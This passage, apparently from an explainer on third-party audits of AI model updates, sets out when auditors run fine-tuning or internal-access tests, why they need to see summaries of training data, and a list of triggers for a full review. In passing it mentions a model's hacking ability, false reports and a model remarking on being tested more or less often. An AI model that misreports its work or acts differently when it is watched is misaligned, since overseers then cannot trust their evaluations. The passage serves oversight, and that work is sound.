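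The hacking result is a reason to spend more time looking for prompts that bring out the same ability. It isn't reason enough on its own to reject this update, because customers can't fine-tune the model. If the company planned to offer fine-tuning in July, the same 13 points could justify holding the update back.

Under scaled access, an auditor with a year-round contract sees a summary of the new training data before testing begins. The summary mentions thousands of security flaws, which the January certificate didn't cover, so the auditor orders the fine-tuning test immediately instead of waiting for a bad result. Finding the false reports still requires long tasks. Access to samples of the data matters because the auditor might have missed the security flaws if the company had described the data only as "debugging".

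For this company, a sensible routine would be to run the benchmarks and the week of text-only tests every month, with fine-tuning and internal access when something calls for them. The approver could write these triggers into the January certificate:

- The tests can't rule out an increase of more than 2 points in a dangerous ability, compared with the January version.
- A serious failure appears in the update and is absent or clearly rarer in the January version.
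- The update mentions being tested much more or much less often.
- The developer has used a new reward signal or a new kind of potentially dangerous training data.
- The developer plans to offer fine-tuning, release the weights or give the model powerful new tools.
- Six months have passed since the last full review.

The developer will usually know first about new rewards, training data and product plans, so the auditor needs access to enough records to check what the developer reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several AI companies, similarly calls for clearer standards on what companies disclose to their assessors.
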